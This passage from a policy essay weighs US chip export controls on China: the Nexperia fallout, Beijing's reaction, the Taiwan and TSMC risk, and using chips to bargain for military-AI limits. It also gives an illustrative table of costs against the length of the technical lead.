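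Export controls can also hurt allies. In autumn 2025 the American rule on subsidiaries threatened Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips, not AI chips. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government said it had acted because of bad management, not American pressure, but the American rule made the question of the company's ownership much more urgent.

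### Provocation or bargaining tool?

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two leaders had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Critics fear that such rules convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep China weak, and so worsen the security dilemma. If Beijing believes this, it has less reason to discuss limits on military AI, especially limits that would preserve the American lead.

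The most serious worry about export controls backfiring concerns Taiwan, where a war would probably stop production at TSMC. If Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, both China and the United States would lose their supply in a war, but if the controls work perfectly, only the United States and its friends would lose it. China might see that as an advantage if it feared that American AI was about to become overwhelming.

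This effect is probably modest today. China still buys huge numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan, and an invasion would risk sanctions, a blockade and a war with the United States. China's claim to the island is also much older than TSMC. Controls that weakened the PLA would make an invasion harder. The danger would grow if American AI pulled far ahead while China had no way to catch up, which would require the controls to work much better than they seem to have so far.

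Others argue that a lead in chips gives the United States something to offer China, which would give up little for chips it could already buy freely. In principle, the United States could sell China more chips in return for limits on military AI. It could also require that the chips stay in data centres that inspectors can monitor, which would provide some of the verification that arms control needs.

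So far Washington has traded its controls for magnets and tariff deals. When it allowed sales of the H200, it asked for 25% of the revenue but no public commitment from China on military AI. Washington's frequent reversals also make the chips less useful in a bargain, because Beijing can't count on a promise to keep selling them. And when Washington calls a control essential to national security and then trades it for minerals, its allies have reason to doubt the next one.

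The events of November 2026 support neither side fully. The remote access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), so controls don't rule out talks. But the guardrails are vague, and China has broken off talks over other disputes. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

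### Does the cost depend on how long the lead lasts?

Suppose the controls cost the United States 20 a year in sales that China would otherwise have made possible, and that each year of a technical lead is worth 50. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the net result over 15 years:

| | The lead lasts 5 years | The lead lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Without controls, China would have kept buying for 15 years** | 250 − 300 = −50 | 750 − 300 = 450 |
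| **China would have stopped buying after 5 years anyway** | 250 − 100 = 150 | 750 − 100 = 650 |

If the lead is short, the controls are a mistake only if China would have kept buying chips long after it could make its own. Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests it wouldn't have. But if a year's lead is worth only 10 instead of 50, the controls lose money in every case except the last, where they gain 50. People who expect superintelligence within five years would value each year of lead far more, and people who think the PLA mostly needs drones would value it less.

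The table leaves out retaliation and the risk of war. If the American lead is short, the lasting damage is mostly commercial, because American companies will have lost the Chinese market and will also have to compete with Huawei in Malaysia and Brazil. A long lead makes lost sales easier to bear but gives Beijing more reason to use its minerals as leverage or put pressure on Taiwan. It would also give Washington more bargaining power, because China would concede more for access to chips that it didn't expect to match within a few years.
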